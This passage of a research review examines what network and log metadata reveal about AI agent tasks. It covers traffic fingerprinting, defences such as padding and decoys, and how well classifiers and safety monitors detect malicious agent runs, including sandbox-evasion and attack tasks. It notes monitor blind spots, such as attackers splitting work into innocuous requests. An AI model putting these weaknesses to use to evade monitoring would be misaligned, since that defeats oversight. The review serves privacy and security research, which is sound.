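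The observer in the study sees every domain, along with the order, times and sizes of the visits, but no full page addresses, search terms or page contents. The researchers assume that the user has no VPN and does not encrypt website lookups or server names, and that the observer watches the whole session. An internet provider or an employer's firewall could realistically have this view of a user who takes no precautions.

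To test whether the domains revealed the request, the researchers gave a language model five example prompts with their domain lists. The model then tried to reconstruct the prompts behind 20 new lists. Another model scored each reconstruction against the original from 0 to 1 in four respects.

| What the reconstruction should match | Average score |
|---|---|
| The kind of task, such as comparing or planning | 0.77 |
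| The kind of source, such as a travel site or health database | 0.74 |
| The level of detail, such as a country or a city | 0.64 |
| The specific subject | 0.52 |

The paper's claim to recover "over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge" in prompts is based on the two highest scores. These scores measure how similar the reconstructed prompt is to the original, not how much of the original the observer recovers. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a comparison of Italian and Spanish visas for remote workers, and the reconstructed prompt is about work visas in southern Europe. The researchers count this as a success because both prompts would lead an agent to similar sites. An observer would learn that the user might be planning to move abroad, but not to which country.

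The 73% figure also comes from the agent that leaked the most. The same two scores were between 0.54 and 0.63 for two other agents that ran locally. A model given only 2% of the domains still scored 0.35 and 0.41, so zero is not the right baseline for these scores.

With only 40% of the domains, the two scores were 0.77 and 0.70, almost as high as with the full list. Adding the times of the visits did not consistently improve them, so nearly all the useful information was in the domain names.

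### Traits from a week of research

Jeong and colleagues then tested whether several sessions would expose lasting traits. They used 35 invented personas, each with 32 traits such as age, religion and employment status. To imitate a week of browsing, a language model wrote three to five requests for each of seven sessions. It worked five selected traits into the requests, either openly or by implication. Another model guessed all 32 traits from the domains. Each guess scored from 0 to 1 depending on how close it was to the truth.

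After three sessions, the observer could infer 6 to 10 traits with a score above 0.7 for most personas. After seven sessions, it could usually infer 12 to 14, and at most 19. The average scores rose much less, from 0.39 to 0.45 for demographic traits and from 0.68 to 0.73 for occupational ones. Longer observation therefore looks more useful when measured by the number of traits above 0.7 than by the average scores.

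The highest scores were 0.98 for health insurance and 0.90 for veteran status. If the personas resemble the US population, most have insurance and few are veterans, so an observer could score highly without seeing any traffic by always guessing the more common answer. The scores of 0.73 to 0.77 for traits such as religion, race and marital status may be more informative, but the same problem could affect them.

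The personas are a more serious limitation because the researchers deliberately put the selected traits into the requests. A real person might use a research agent for months without asking anything related to religion. Traits that the researchers had not selected usually scored lower, though often still above 0.5. Real users also share computers and research things for other people. But an internet provider could watch for years instead of a week.

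Song, Wang and Martin (2026) report a similar result in *PersonaFingerprint* without using domain names. They had agents browse ten websites in the style of 15 written personas, such as a bargain hunter or a cautious reader. A classifier that could also label a style as unfamiliar identified the persona about 84% of the time from the sizes and timing of 1,000 packets. But it had trained on traffic from the same 15 personas, so it was recognising known browsing styles rather than discovering facts about a stranger.

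A later comparison gives reason to doubt that these methods work well on new people. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested adapted versions of AgentPrint and of Jeong and colleagues' method on newer agents, using 500 separate questions and a set of longer conversations involving 26 personas.

| Method | Measure | Separate questions | Conversations with personas |
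|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPrint | Accuracy | 43% | 16% |
| Jeong and colleagues' method | F1 score | 0.73 | 0.08 |

Both methods did far worse on the personas. For AgentPrint, the researchers put all of each persona's traffic in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not score well by matching traffic to a persona it had been trained on. The methods had to predict different categories from those in the original studies, so the comparison is not a strict replication. The researchers were also comparing these methods with their own, and may have put less effort into tuning them. Still, the results suggest that inferring the subject of one request is much easier than building an accurate profile of a person.

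### Confidential plans

Both original studies warn that agent activity could reveal business secrets. Jeong and colleagues describe employees who use research agents to study competitors, plan products or consider acquisitions. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* suggests that a company could infer a rival's projects from the specialised agents it uses. Neither study tests these scenarios.

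Inferences about a user's plans are harder to test than inferences about their occupation because there is no standard list of plans to choose from. An unusual plan is somewhat harder to identify from packet patterns, since Dangol's classifier did little better than chance on unfamiliar workflows.

The plan has much less protection against an observer who can read names, because a language model's training already covers what a competition regulator does. Jeong and colleagues' model still scored 0.67 for the kind of task and 0.63 for the kind of source when given no examples. That test used ordinary research questions, but the same ability would help with a plan the observer had never encountered.

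What an observer infers also depends on what they already suspect. To someone with no prior knowledge, visits to a rival's website and a regulator's website could mean an acquisition, a complaint about unfair competition or routine market research. A trader who has heard rumours of a takeover might treat the same visits as confirmation. The trader could easily be wrong, because companies research their rivals far more often than they buy them.

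A safety service might not need to combine any records, since a single folder name such as "Clients/Northwind/Acquisition" could reveal the plan.

### Ghost tool calls

Agents that make tool calls they are likely to need in advance can reveal users' possible plans before the users mention them. Mohammadi and colleagues call the advance calls that an agent then abandons "ghost tool calls."

In one example, a user asks an agent about ending a lease, and the agent looks up registered letters while it is still answering. The user then asks how to send a tracked letter, so the agent guessed correctly. But it also searched for personal loans, which the user never mentioned. The companies that received these searches can keep both searches and can't necessarily tell which one reflected the user's intentions.

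Deleting the abandoned calls from the agent's own records doesn't help, because the outside companies already have them. Restricting advance calls to read-only tools doesn't help either. A search changes nothing on the provider's system, but the provider still learns what the agent was looking for.

The researchers therefore propose "privacy contracts", rules that the agent's software applies before a call leaves the user's system. The software labels each call according to how sensitive its arguments and destination are, who will see it and how likely the agent is to need it. The rules then lead to one of five actions:

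- allow the call
- rewrite its arguments in more general terms
- use a local substitute instead of the outside service
- defer the call until the agent knows it needs the result
- block it

The researchers compared 12 policies, including several of these actions. In one test, an outside observer tried to infer the sensitive subject of each of 30 tasks in health, employment and finance, each run three times. Another model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

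| Policy for advance calls | Observer infers the subject | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 26% | 78% |
| Allow only tools that read information | 23% | 78% |
| Clean up the records afterwards | 23% | 78% |
| Make no advance calls | 7% | 83% |
| Defer uncertain calls | 4% | 79% |
| Rewrite sensitive arguments | 3% | 79% |
| Use local substitutes | 0% | 79% |

The policies differ greatly in privacy, but their differences in task success are too small to separate them. Policies that acted before the call was sent reduced the leak, while cleaning up afterwards made little difference. The same pattern appeared in a larger test with 150 tasks and with other models as the observer.

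The simplest remedy is to make no advance calls, which may add little delay. In timing tests, advance calls reduced the typical waiting time by 5% with one tool, and by 12% when the agent made at least three calls at once. Many users would probably accept that delay for a confidential task.

The contracts also depend on correct labels. The prototype's labelling program had an F1 score of only 0.10 for the sensitivity of arguments, measured against a stronger model's judgements. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that their comparison still holds because every policy used the same labels, but they acknowledge that a real guarantee would need a much better program. The software would also have to check every route by which a call's details could leave, including error reports and activity logs.

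A remote safety service that receives the arguments of every tool call also receives the agent's wrong guesses about the user. The agent's own software can identify which calls the agent abandoned and could label them in the record. Without those labels, the service might attribute a plan to the user that only the agent had considered.

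## Measures that reduce the leak and what they cost

An AI provider can hide information from a network observer by changing the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. This doesn't limit what a safety service learns, because the service receives its records by design. A customer who wants to limit that has to send the service less data.

### Padding and grouping

A server can hide packet lengths completely by padding every packet to the same size, or partly by adding a random number of bytes to each. It can also group tokens and send them less often. Wei and colleagues tested all three measures against their own method of identifying which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. The table shows the method's accuracy for three ways of drafting tokens, at a temperature of 0.8.

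| Measure | LADE | BiLD | REST | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 49% | 100% | |
| Group 20 rounds of tokens | 9% | 11% | 52% | Longer waits between pieces of text |
| Add up to 48 random bytes | About 2% | About 2% | 27% | 5 to 8 times as much text data |
| Pad to 1,024 bytes | 2% | 2% | 2% | 230 times as much text data |

Only fixed padding reduced accuracy to the level of guessing for all three. Packets would grow proportionally less than the figure of 230 suggests, because it leaves out the overhead that every packet already has. The figure implies that the average packet held about 4.5 bytes of text before padding. With the 91 bytes of overhead in Cloudflare's example about Portugal, the whole packet would grow about 12-fold.

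Random padding uses less bandwidth but hides a reply's total size poorly, because the random amounts average out over many packets. If a server adds between 0 and 48 bytes to each of 500 packets, the total padding will almost always be between about 11,400 and 12,600 bytes.

Padding each token to a common length is not enough when a server sends several tokens in one packet, because the packet's size still shows how many there are. Wei and colleagues' method was more than 50% accurate despite this padding.

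*Whisper Leak* reports tests of random padding, grouping and dummy packets, which are meaningless packets the server mixes in with real ones. The summary results are for GPT-4o mini, on which these defences were less effective than usual. The scores measure how well a classifier found conversations about money laundering.

| Measure | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
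| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers tested padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two measures by altering recorded traffic. They consider the leak that remains after padding unlikely to be a practical risk with current methods. The score after padding was still 92.9%, but small drops near the top of this scale matter a great deal for mass surveillance. In the main experiment, models that scored between 90% and 94% had a projected precision of at most 1.5% at 20% recall, when one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. The comparison is rough because the padding test used separately collected traffic. Padding would protect a single suspect less than it would protect people from mass surveillance.

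In simulations, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Results from live services that already group tokens are less encouraging. Alibaba's Qwen models averaged 4.4 tokens per packet, and the classifier still scored about 99% on them.

Dummy packets don't delay the reply, but they typically double or triple the traffic, and their effect varied widely. When the classifier used only packet sizes, the dummy packets lowered its score from 90.0% to 72.1% on Grok 3 mini but did not lower it on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

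### What providers deployed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. According to *Whisper Leak*, OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September, and Microsoft by October for models on its Azure cloud service. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

OpenAI's fix adds random characters to each piece of a streamed reply, in an extra field called "obfuscation". Microsoft copied this method, and Mistral added a similar field. Microsoft assessed its own Azure service and says it verified that the fix reduces the threat to a level it no longer considers practical.

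The padding is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a documentation page for one of its programming libraries. Customers can switch it off to save a little bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. That network usually includes at least one internet provider, so few customers with sensitive work would have good reason to switch it off.

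By contrast, the October 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who built NetEcho, describes OpenAI's API as grouping tokens but not padding them. They may have collected their traffic before the August fix. If so, their 73% accuracy in identifying topics on that API shows that grouping alone is weak protection. Their broader finding, that a provider's fix protects only its own connection, does not depend on when they collected the traffic.

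Microsoft also advises users to choose providers that have deployed fixes, turn off streaming where they can, and use a VPN. A VPN hides the destination from the local network, but the VPN company can still see the sizes and timing of the traffic.

### Changing what the model or agent does

Users can also alter the activity that produces the traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier identified models with 93.2% accuracy, which fell only to 69.5% when prompts were reworded and to between 75% and 89% when the model's temperature was changed. The classifier was trained on traffic with the original wording and temperature, so these changes may protect less against an observer with more varied samples.

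For research agents, *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* tests decoys. The agent runs extra requests on other subjects alongside the real one and discards their results, so an observer sees a mixture of websites. With five decoys, the observer's score for recognising the kind of task fell from 0.77 to 0.57. A single decoy produced most of that drop, lowering the score to 0.61.

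The paper reports that its defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average. This matches the average fall across six measures of prompt recovery with five decoys. A language model's overall rating of similarity fell by 58%, and the other five measures fell by 20% to 27%.

Decoys protected some traits much better than others. Decoys based on an invented person unlike the user lowered the median score for occupational traits from 0.90 to 0.68. Scores for demographic traits fell only from 0.44 to 0.41, and scores for behavioural traits did not change.

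Five decoys also mean that the agent does six jobs instead of one, and the researchers only partly measured this overhead. Visiting fewer websites is a better trade-off. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the sites, the observer's score for the kind of task fell to 0.61, as it did with one decoy, and a model's rating of the agent's reports barely changed (8.54, compared with 8.55 before). Report quality fell clearly only when they kept 2% of the sites.

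### Hiding a whole workflow

An agent's workflow is harder to hide than a single reply, because the number and order of its messages also reveal the task. Dangol tested several message transport systems that hide metadata.

Like Tor, a mixnet relays traffic through several computers, but it also mixes many users' messages and delays them, which makes it harder to match what enters the network with what leaves it. Dangol compared Tor and a mixnet with a purpose-built layer that sends data in constant-size units at a fixed pace.

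The test used simulated workflows in six classes, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. The simulations used sizes and timings measured on real connections. The third column adds fresh identifiers, meaning that agents use a new address for each interaction.

| Transport | Classifier accuracy | With fresh identifiers | Time per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encrypted web connection | 99% | 92% | 0.26 s |
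| Tor | 98% | 65% | 5.89 s |
| Nym, a mixnet | 97% | 73% | 8.26 s |
| Constant size and pace | 100% | 32% | 1.62 s |

Tor made workflows 22 times slower and Nym made them 32 times slower, but on their own they barely reduced the observer's accuracy. Both are designed to hide who is communicating, and the observer in this test was close enough to the agent to see the number and sizes of its messages.

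Dangol also measured how much extra data each defence requires, this time against an observer who had trained on the protected traffic. Rounding message sizes up to a few standard lengths used 1.5 times as much data and left the observer's accuracy at 99%. Adding bursts of dummy messages left it at 98%. Constant message sizes and pacing, with fresh identifiers, reduced it to 37% but used about five times as much data. Accuracy fell to chance only when Dangol turned every workflow into the same constant stream, again with fresh identifiers, which used 16 times as much data.

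Oblivious HTTP, an existing internet standard, sends each request through a relay that can identify the sender but can't read the request. The relay forwards it to a gateway that reads it without receiving the sender's identity. The classifier still identified 65% of workflows, because the standard doesn't change the size or timing of the traffic. Adding a constant stream lowered accuracy to 30% but required about 13 times as much data and made the delay about 11 times as long. Dangol attributes the remaining accuracy to tiny timing differences in a test that ran on one computer.

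Full concealment may be unnecessary if the main concern is interference. To interfere with valuable workflows, an observer has to pick them out reliably, which is harder than doing better than chance on average. In one test, constant sizes and pacing with fresh identifiers left classification accuracy at 37.5%, but the observer's score for selecting workflows to target was 0.02, where 0 is no better than chance. In Dangol's closed test of interference, a competitor captured every high-value workflow before padding. After padding, it captured 53% in the version of the test where a competitor without metadata would capture 50%.

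These measures also work poorly until nearly everyone uses them. In Dangol's simulation, constant sizes and fresh identifiers had no effect when a quarter of the services adopted them, because a partly protected workflow is itself a recognisable pattern. The classifier was still right 91% of the time when half of the services adopted them, and 79% of the time when three-quarters did.

### The organisation's own audit

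Companies also study encrypted traffic for their own security, so a defence that hides a pattern from an eavesdropper also hides it from them. *ANT* shows how companies could audit this traffic. It tests 13 existing classifiers, most of them designed to identify websites or applications, on agent traffic that includes malicious sessions.

The harm that padding would do to an audit of this kind is hard to estimate because *ANT*'s main test set has only 20 malicious sessions out of 209. Each one accounts for five percentage points of recall, so a modest loss of detection would be difficult to measure.

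The objection is weak for agents that a company manages, because the company can collect better records from the agent's software or from a gateway that decrypts the traffic. Dangol points out that any party that handles the messages themselves still sees their sizes, number and order, and the names of the services involved, whatever transport carries them.

The objection is stronger for agents that employees install without approval. Padding leaves the destination visible, so the company can still see that someone is using an AI service, but it can infer less about the task. Tor and mixnets can also hide the destination, so a company that relies on network audits has good reason to restrict them on its own machines. Decoys fill the company's logs with research that no employee asked for, so the agent's software would need to label them for the auditors.

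### Sending a safety service less

A company that relies on software records has to decide how much of them to share with an outside safety service. The table compares several ways to reduce what the service receives. The effects on safety are inferences from what each record would contain, because the studies above measured what observers lose, not how well a safety service would work with less data.

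| Change to the records | Question the service can still answer | Question it can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove data sizes | Which tools ran, and in what order? | Did an unusually large amount of data leave? |
| Remove tool names | How many calls did the agent make, and how many failed? | Did the agent read a file and then send an email? |
| Round times to the hour | Was the agent active at night? | Does this call match an entry in the firewall's log? |
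| Change the user's pseudonym daily | Did anything harmful happen within one day? | Has the same user been trying for weeks? |
| Send only department totals | Has the number of refused requests risen? | Which session caused the rise? |
| Add calibrated noise to totals | Has there been a large change across many people? | Did one particular person do something harmful? |

**Removing fields.** Removing one measurement may protect the user very little, because measurements overlap. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier still identified the model about 96% of the time with either timings or packet sizes removed. But a safety rule may depend on the missing field. In the contract review, the agent sent 2.9 KB to an outside tool. Without the size, the record would look the same if the agent had sent the company's entire customer database.

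Text that names a subject is a better candidate for removal than numbers. Jeong and colleagues found that an observer who saw full web addresses scored 0.62 for the specific subject of a request, while one who saw only domain names scored 0.52. The language model's overall rating of similarity fell from 0.60 to 0.42. A service that receives only domains can still check them against a list of known malicious sites.

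**Coarser times.** If Claude Code's records gave only the hour, all six rows of the contract review would read 14:00. The service could still follow the order of events if each had a sequence number, but it could not tell whether the agent made 50 calls in a second or over half an hour unless the record kept each call's duration. Rounding the times may add little privacy where the records include domain names, since times did not consistently help Jeong and colleagues' observer.

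**Rotating pseudonyms.** Replacing installation 91c4 with a new random label each day would make it harder to build a profile of its user. This works only if every other lasting identifier also changes or disappears, including account numbers, email addresses and distinctive folder names. It also protects the user more than it hides the task. On Dangol's recorded traffic between real agents, fresh identifiers alone did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, which stayed at six times chance.

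Changing users' pseudonyms every day makes attacks harder to detect, because an attacker who works over many days looks like many unrelated users. The customer could keep the list that matches pseudonyms to people and consult it when the service raises an alert, but the service would first have to detect something suspicious within a single day's activity.

Changing identifiers also conflicts with systems that rate agents by tracking all their dealings. Dangol suggests that an agent could instead present signed statements about its past work, without revealing whom it worked for.

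Aggregating activity into department totals hides individual sessions and the order of steps within them. A total of 12 outside emails could mean that 12 people sent one each or that one agent sent 12. Totals also give small groups little protection. If a department's total rises by 30 in the week that one person joins, the service can guess fairly accurately how much that person used the agent.

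### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses this weakness by adding random noise to a total before anyone outside sees it. The amount of noise depends on how much one person could change the result. A reporting method has this property, at a level written as ε (epsilon), if the following holds for any two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, and for any group of possible results:

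probability of those results with the first set ≤ e^ε × probability with the second set

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Suppose a company reports how many employees had an agent request refused in the "cyber" category this week. One employee can change that count by at most one. With ε = 0.5, a common method adds enough noise that the reported count falls within about 6 of the true count 95% of the time. Including any one employee's data then makes any given result at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely.

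The service would easily detect a rise from 3 employees to 60, but not one from 3 to 4, even if the fourth person was planning an attack. The method is meant to hide changes that small, so it suits questions about trends but cannot support alerts about individuals.

Repeated reports weaken the guarantee because their values of ε add up. After 52 weekly reports at 0.5 each, the total is 26. The limit is then e^26, or about 200 billion, which is too high to be meaningful. To keep the total at 0.5 for the year, the company would need 52 times as much noise each week, and the reported number could easily be wrong by 300.

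The same definition can apply to network traffic. *Whisper Leak* describes NetShaper, a 2024 system that adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals to give this kind of guarantee. NetShaper runs on a device between the user and the internet, so one installation can protect several applications, and its operator can choose how much bandwidth and delay to accept for privacy.

Noise calibrated to hide one person does not hide a plan that involves many people. If 40 employees begin using a patent-search tool for the same acquisition, the count of users rises by 40, far more than noise of about 6 can hide. To hide the acquisition, the company would have to calibrate the noise to the whole group, making it 40 times as large, and the reported count could then be wrong by as much as 240.

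## What a monitor can detect from metadata alone

A network observer can often tell what type of task an agent is doing, but a monitor needs to know whether the task is harmful. An agent writing a payroll program and one writing malware may call the same tools in the same order. *ANT*, the October 2026 study of how companies could audit encrypted agent traffic, measures how well existing classifiers separate harmful agent work from harmless work.

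### How the ANT test worked

The researchers ran agents 3,114 times on 20 tasks and recorded the encrypted traffic and the agent's own log for each run. They used Claude Code with three different models, Codex, and Qwen Code. Seventeen of the tasks were legitimate and fell into four scenarios: programming and data analysis, general knowledge questions, assessing scientific evidence, and operating applications such as online shops and calendars.

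The fifth scenario, cybersecurity misuse, had 416 runs of three tasks:

- malicious code generation, in which the agent writes programs that carry out known attack techniques
- sandbox evasion, in which it tries to get around the limits of a restricted environment for running code
- web penetration, in which it attacks a deliberately vulnerable website

The attacks took place inside isolated test systems. For malicious code generation, the researchers left out runs in which the model only refused.

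The researchers then trained 13 existing classifiers on the traffic. Five classify each network connection separately and combine the results into one classification for the whole run. The other eight, built to identify websites, process the run's packets as a single sequence. The classifiers received packet headers, sizes, timings and directions, but no content. The researchers also masked the IP addresses, which makes the test harder than a real audit, where a company could check destinations against a list of known malicious sites.

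### Scenarios and single steps

The classifiers identified the correct scenario between 43.1% and 72.7% of the time. Random guessing among the five scenarios would be right 20% of the time, but because the scenarios were unequal in size, always answering "general knowledge questions" would be right 34.4% of the time. The weakest classifier was only about nine percentage points better than that fixed answer.

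The classifiers often confused scientific evidence assessment with general knowledge questions, since agents spend much of their time searching in both. They misclassified 35.1% of the evidence runs as general knowledge runs. Connections in the evidence runs lasted 59.5% longer on average and carried 37.4% more packets, but the classifiers didn't reliably use these differences, so a classifier designed for agents might do better.

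Retraining the eight website classifiers on only the traffic between the agent and its model, instead of all the traffic, raised their average accuracy at naming the scenario by 5.6 percentage points. Retraining them on only the remaining traffic lowered it by 4.3 points.

To test single steps, the researchers used a language model to label what the agent was doing at each point in its log, then sorted the labels into 47 groups, such as "search" and "code creation". Each of eight classifiers identified the correct group for between 35.5% and 46.2% of 2,101 steps, compared with 25.1% for always answering "search".

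The ten most common groups contained 72% of the steps but accounted for at least 91% of every classifier's correct answers, so no classifier recognised more than about 15% of the steps in the other 37 groups. Those groups include the steps a security team would most want to find, such as exploit attempts, sandbox probing and SQL injection (inserting database commands through a website's input fields).

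Some of these errors may come from the labels rather than the traffic. The categories "search", "API query" and "browser fetch" overlap, and the researchers' measure of how well the 47 groups separate averaged about 0.16, where 1 means complete separation. The result applies mainly to network observers, since a safety service usually receives labelled steps.

### High accuracy and low recall

All 13 classifiers were more than 90% accurate at deciding whether a run was malicious, yet seven found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Both results are possible because only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so labeling every run harmless would be 90.4% accurate.

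The counts in this table follow from the published rates.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Malicious runs found, of 20 | False alarms, of 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that never raises an alarm | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC and NetMamba | 92.8% | 5 each | 0 |
| TFusion and TrafficFormer | 93.3% | 6 each | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

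AWF was no more accurate than the program that never raises an alarm, because it found three malicious runs but also raised three false alarms.

YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer detected nearly all of the web penetration runs but none of the runs with malicious code generation or sandbox evasion. An agent that attacks a website sends it many unusual requests, which are directly visible in the traffic. When an agent writes malware, it mostly exchanges text with its model, as any coding agent does, and encryption hides what the code is for.

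The design of these four classifiers probably made the problem worse. Each one classifies connections individually, and three of them then label the run by majority vote, so they miss a malicious run if most of its connections look ordinary.

Four of the classifiers that read the whole run as one sequence did fairly well on all three kinds of misuse. One of them, Tik-Tok, had the highest accuracy of any classifier, 98.1%. Deep Fingerprinting found its 17 malicious runs using only the direction of each of the first 5,000 packets. The researchers suggest that agents doing forbidden coding work leave a trace because they repeatedly try to get past security limits, make extra calls to the model and change strategy. A developer's agent stuck on a bug might leave a similar trace.

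None of the 17 legitimate tasks was security work, so the results don't show whether a classifier can distinguish an attack from an authorised security test. The website in the web penetration task was OWASP Juice Shop, which people use to practise finding security flaws. A trainee doing the same exercises with an agent would probably produce network traffic that looks just as malicious.

### If one run in 1,000 were malicious

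Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.011, and 17 of its 19 alerts were correct. A much smaller share would be correct where misuse is rare. For example, if we assume that 100 of a company's 100,000 agent runs are malicious, the same rates would produce 85 correct alerts and about 1,100 false ones, so only about 7% of alerts would be correct.

- The classifier finds 85 of the malicious runs and misses 15.
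- It wrongly flags 1.1% of the 99,900 harmless runs, or about 1,099.
- It raises 1,184 alerts in total, of which about 7% are correct.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share.

| Malicious runs | Correct alerts |
|---|---|
| 20 in 209, as in the test | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

The false positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13% to 3.8%. If one run in 1,000 is malicious, between roughly 2% and 40% of the alerts would be correct.

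If each alert took ten minutes to check, 1,184 alerts would take one person about five weeks. That person would usually need information beyond the traffic, because the traffic alone did not separate these runs.

A classifier that detects fewer malicious runs but never raises a false alarm might suit this situation better. TFusion detected only six malicious runs and raised no false alarms, but the test included just 189 harmless runs, so its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

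### Detection from labelled tool calls

Tool names may not solve the problem either. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested classifiers on records of tool calls, which are closer to what a safety service receives. In the main test, outsiders tampered with an agent's tool calls or their results, for example by changing "true" to "false" in the answer to a safety check. The test included 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks.

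One version of the classifier received only metadata: the name of each tool, the length of its result and a short code computed from its arguments. Another received the text of the arguments and results, converted into numbers that represent its meaning. Zavrak scored each version by how often it ranked a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

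| Information | Score |
|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 |
| Content, same type of classifier | 0.917 |
| Content, best classifier | 0.975 |

The metadata score was also unstable, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 over three repetitions.

Most of these attacks changed the contents of tool calls but not which tools the agent used, so a classifier that couldn't read the contents had little information for detecting them. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that change the sequence of tools, such as tricking an agent into reading a customer file and emailing it to a stranger. Zavrak's metadata also left out times and past sessions, both of which a service could get from Claude Code's default events.

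Another of Zavrak's results gives a reason to doubt *ANT*'s better figures. The metadata score of 0.640 was for tasks the classifier had not seen in training. When training and test sessions shared tasks, the score rose to 0.898, because the classifier had learned which tools went with which task. *ANT* split the runs of each task between training and testing, so all three misuse tasks appeared in both. Deep Fingerprinting may have partly learned to recognise those three tasks, and the study does not test it on a new kind of misuse.

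Access to content doesn't solve the problem of rare misuse either. Zavrak's best content classifier found 92.7% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. If one session in 1,000 were under attack, only about 1.3% of its alerts would be correct. This is lower than the 7% for Deep Fingerprinting, but the two classifiers looked for different attacks, so the figures don't show that traffic is better evidence than content. A separate content classifier found only 37% of the attacks that changed only a tool's input.

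The advantage of content may be somewhat overstated because all the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the content classifiers might partly have recognised that model's writing style.

### Request rates in an espionage campaign

Providers have metadata that these experiments lacked, including payment methods, sign-in addresses and the activity of thousands of accounts at once. Anthropic has published several cases that show how it uses such data. It could also read content in these investigations, so the cases don't show what it could have detected from metadata alone.

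In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, a handful of them successfully. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests and sustained several operations per second. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the pace, volume and pattern of activity showed that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human direction. The agents also took in far more data than they wrote, which Anthropic treats as further evidence that they were analysing stolen information instead of explaining things to a person.

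Metadata therefore helped to establish how the attackers worked, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the request rate or another signal led to their detection, which it attributes to the "sustained nature" of the attack. A high request rate would be weak evidence of an attack anyway, because automated software tests can produce one too.

The content of a single request was also weak evidence. The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms. A monitor had to connect many requests to recognise the attack.

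Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate their agents, not in technical skill. Some orchestration should be visible in metadata, for instance when one account runs dozens of agents in parallel. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, but the published description does not include the share found by each.

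### Stolen credentials

Companies connect their software to an AI provider with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. If a criminal steals the key, the provider attributes the criminal's activity to that customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group who used one stolen key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys.

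Metadata ought to help detect stolen credentials, because a thief may connect from a different place, work at different hours or use different tools. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says credential theft is difficult to detect unless the company can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. It doesn't distinguish abnormal metadata from abnormal content, and neither publication describes a stolen key that Anthropic found through metadata alone.

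A thief's activity can also be hard to distinguish from the owner's. The hacktivist's requests blended in with the legitimate traffic on the same keys. If a company's agents already make 50,000 requests a day from rented cloud servers, another 500 from a similar server may not look unusual. The same 500 requests would stand out on a key normally used for 20 a day.

Detecting abnormal behaviour also requires a record of normal behaviour. Anthropic's new system for enterprise customers will look for signs of stolen credentials over a rolling period, but Help Net Security points out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the company has not disclosed how long that period is. If it is short, the system could miss a thief who uses a key only occasionally.

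### Coordinated accounts that copy a model

The clearest reported use of metadata is against illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects answers from a rival's model to train its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The investigators used metadata and content to answer different questions.

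| Question | Evidence from metadata | Evidence from content |
|---|---|---|
| Do the accounts work together? | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing | Variations of one prompt across hundreds of accounts |
| Are they copying the model? | Very large volumes | A focus on a few valuable skills, and requests to write out reasoning step by step |
| Who controls them? | IP addresses, technical infrastructure and details attached to requests | None listed |

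Metadata was most useful for identifying who was responsible. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched details attached to other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It doesn't explain what those details were. If they included usernames or email addresses, they were much more revealing than times and sizes. Other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed the attribution for some of the campaigns.

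Timing gave further evidence against MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, the accounts redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also compared the timing of the campaign with MiniMax's public product plans.

Content mattered more than metadata for establishing what the accounts were doing. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Metadata could link the accounts to the reseller, but would be much less useful for separating a laboratory's requests from an ordinary customer's. A single prompt would not be enough to identify distillation either. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless unless thousands of near-copies arrive from coordinated accounts.

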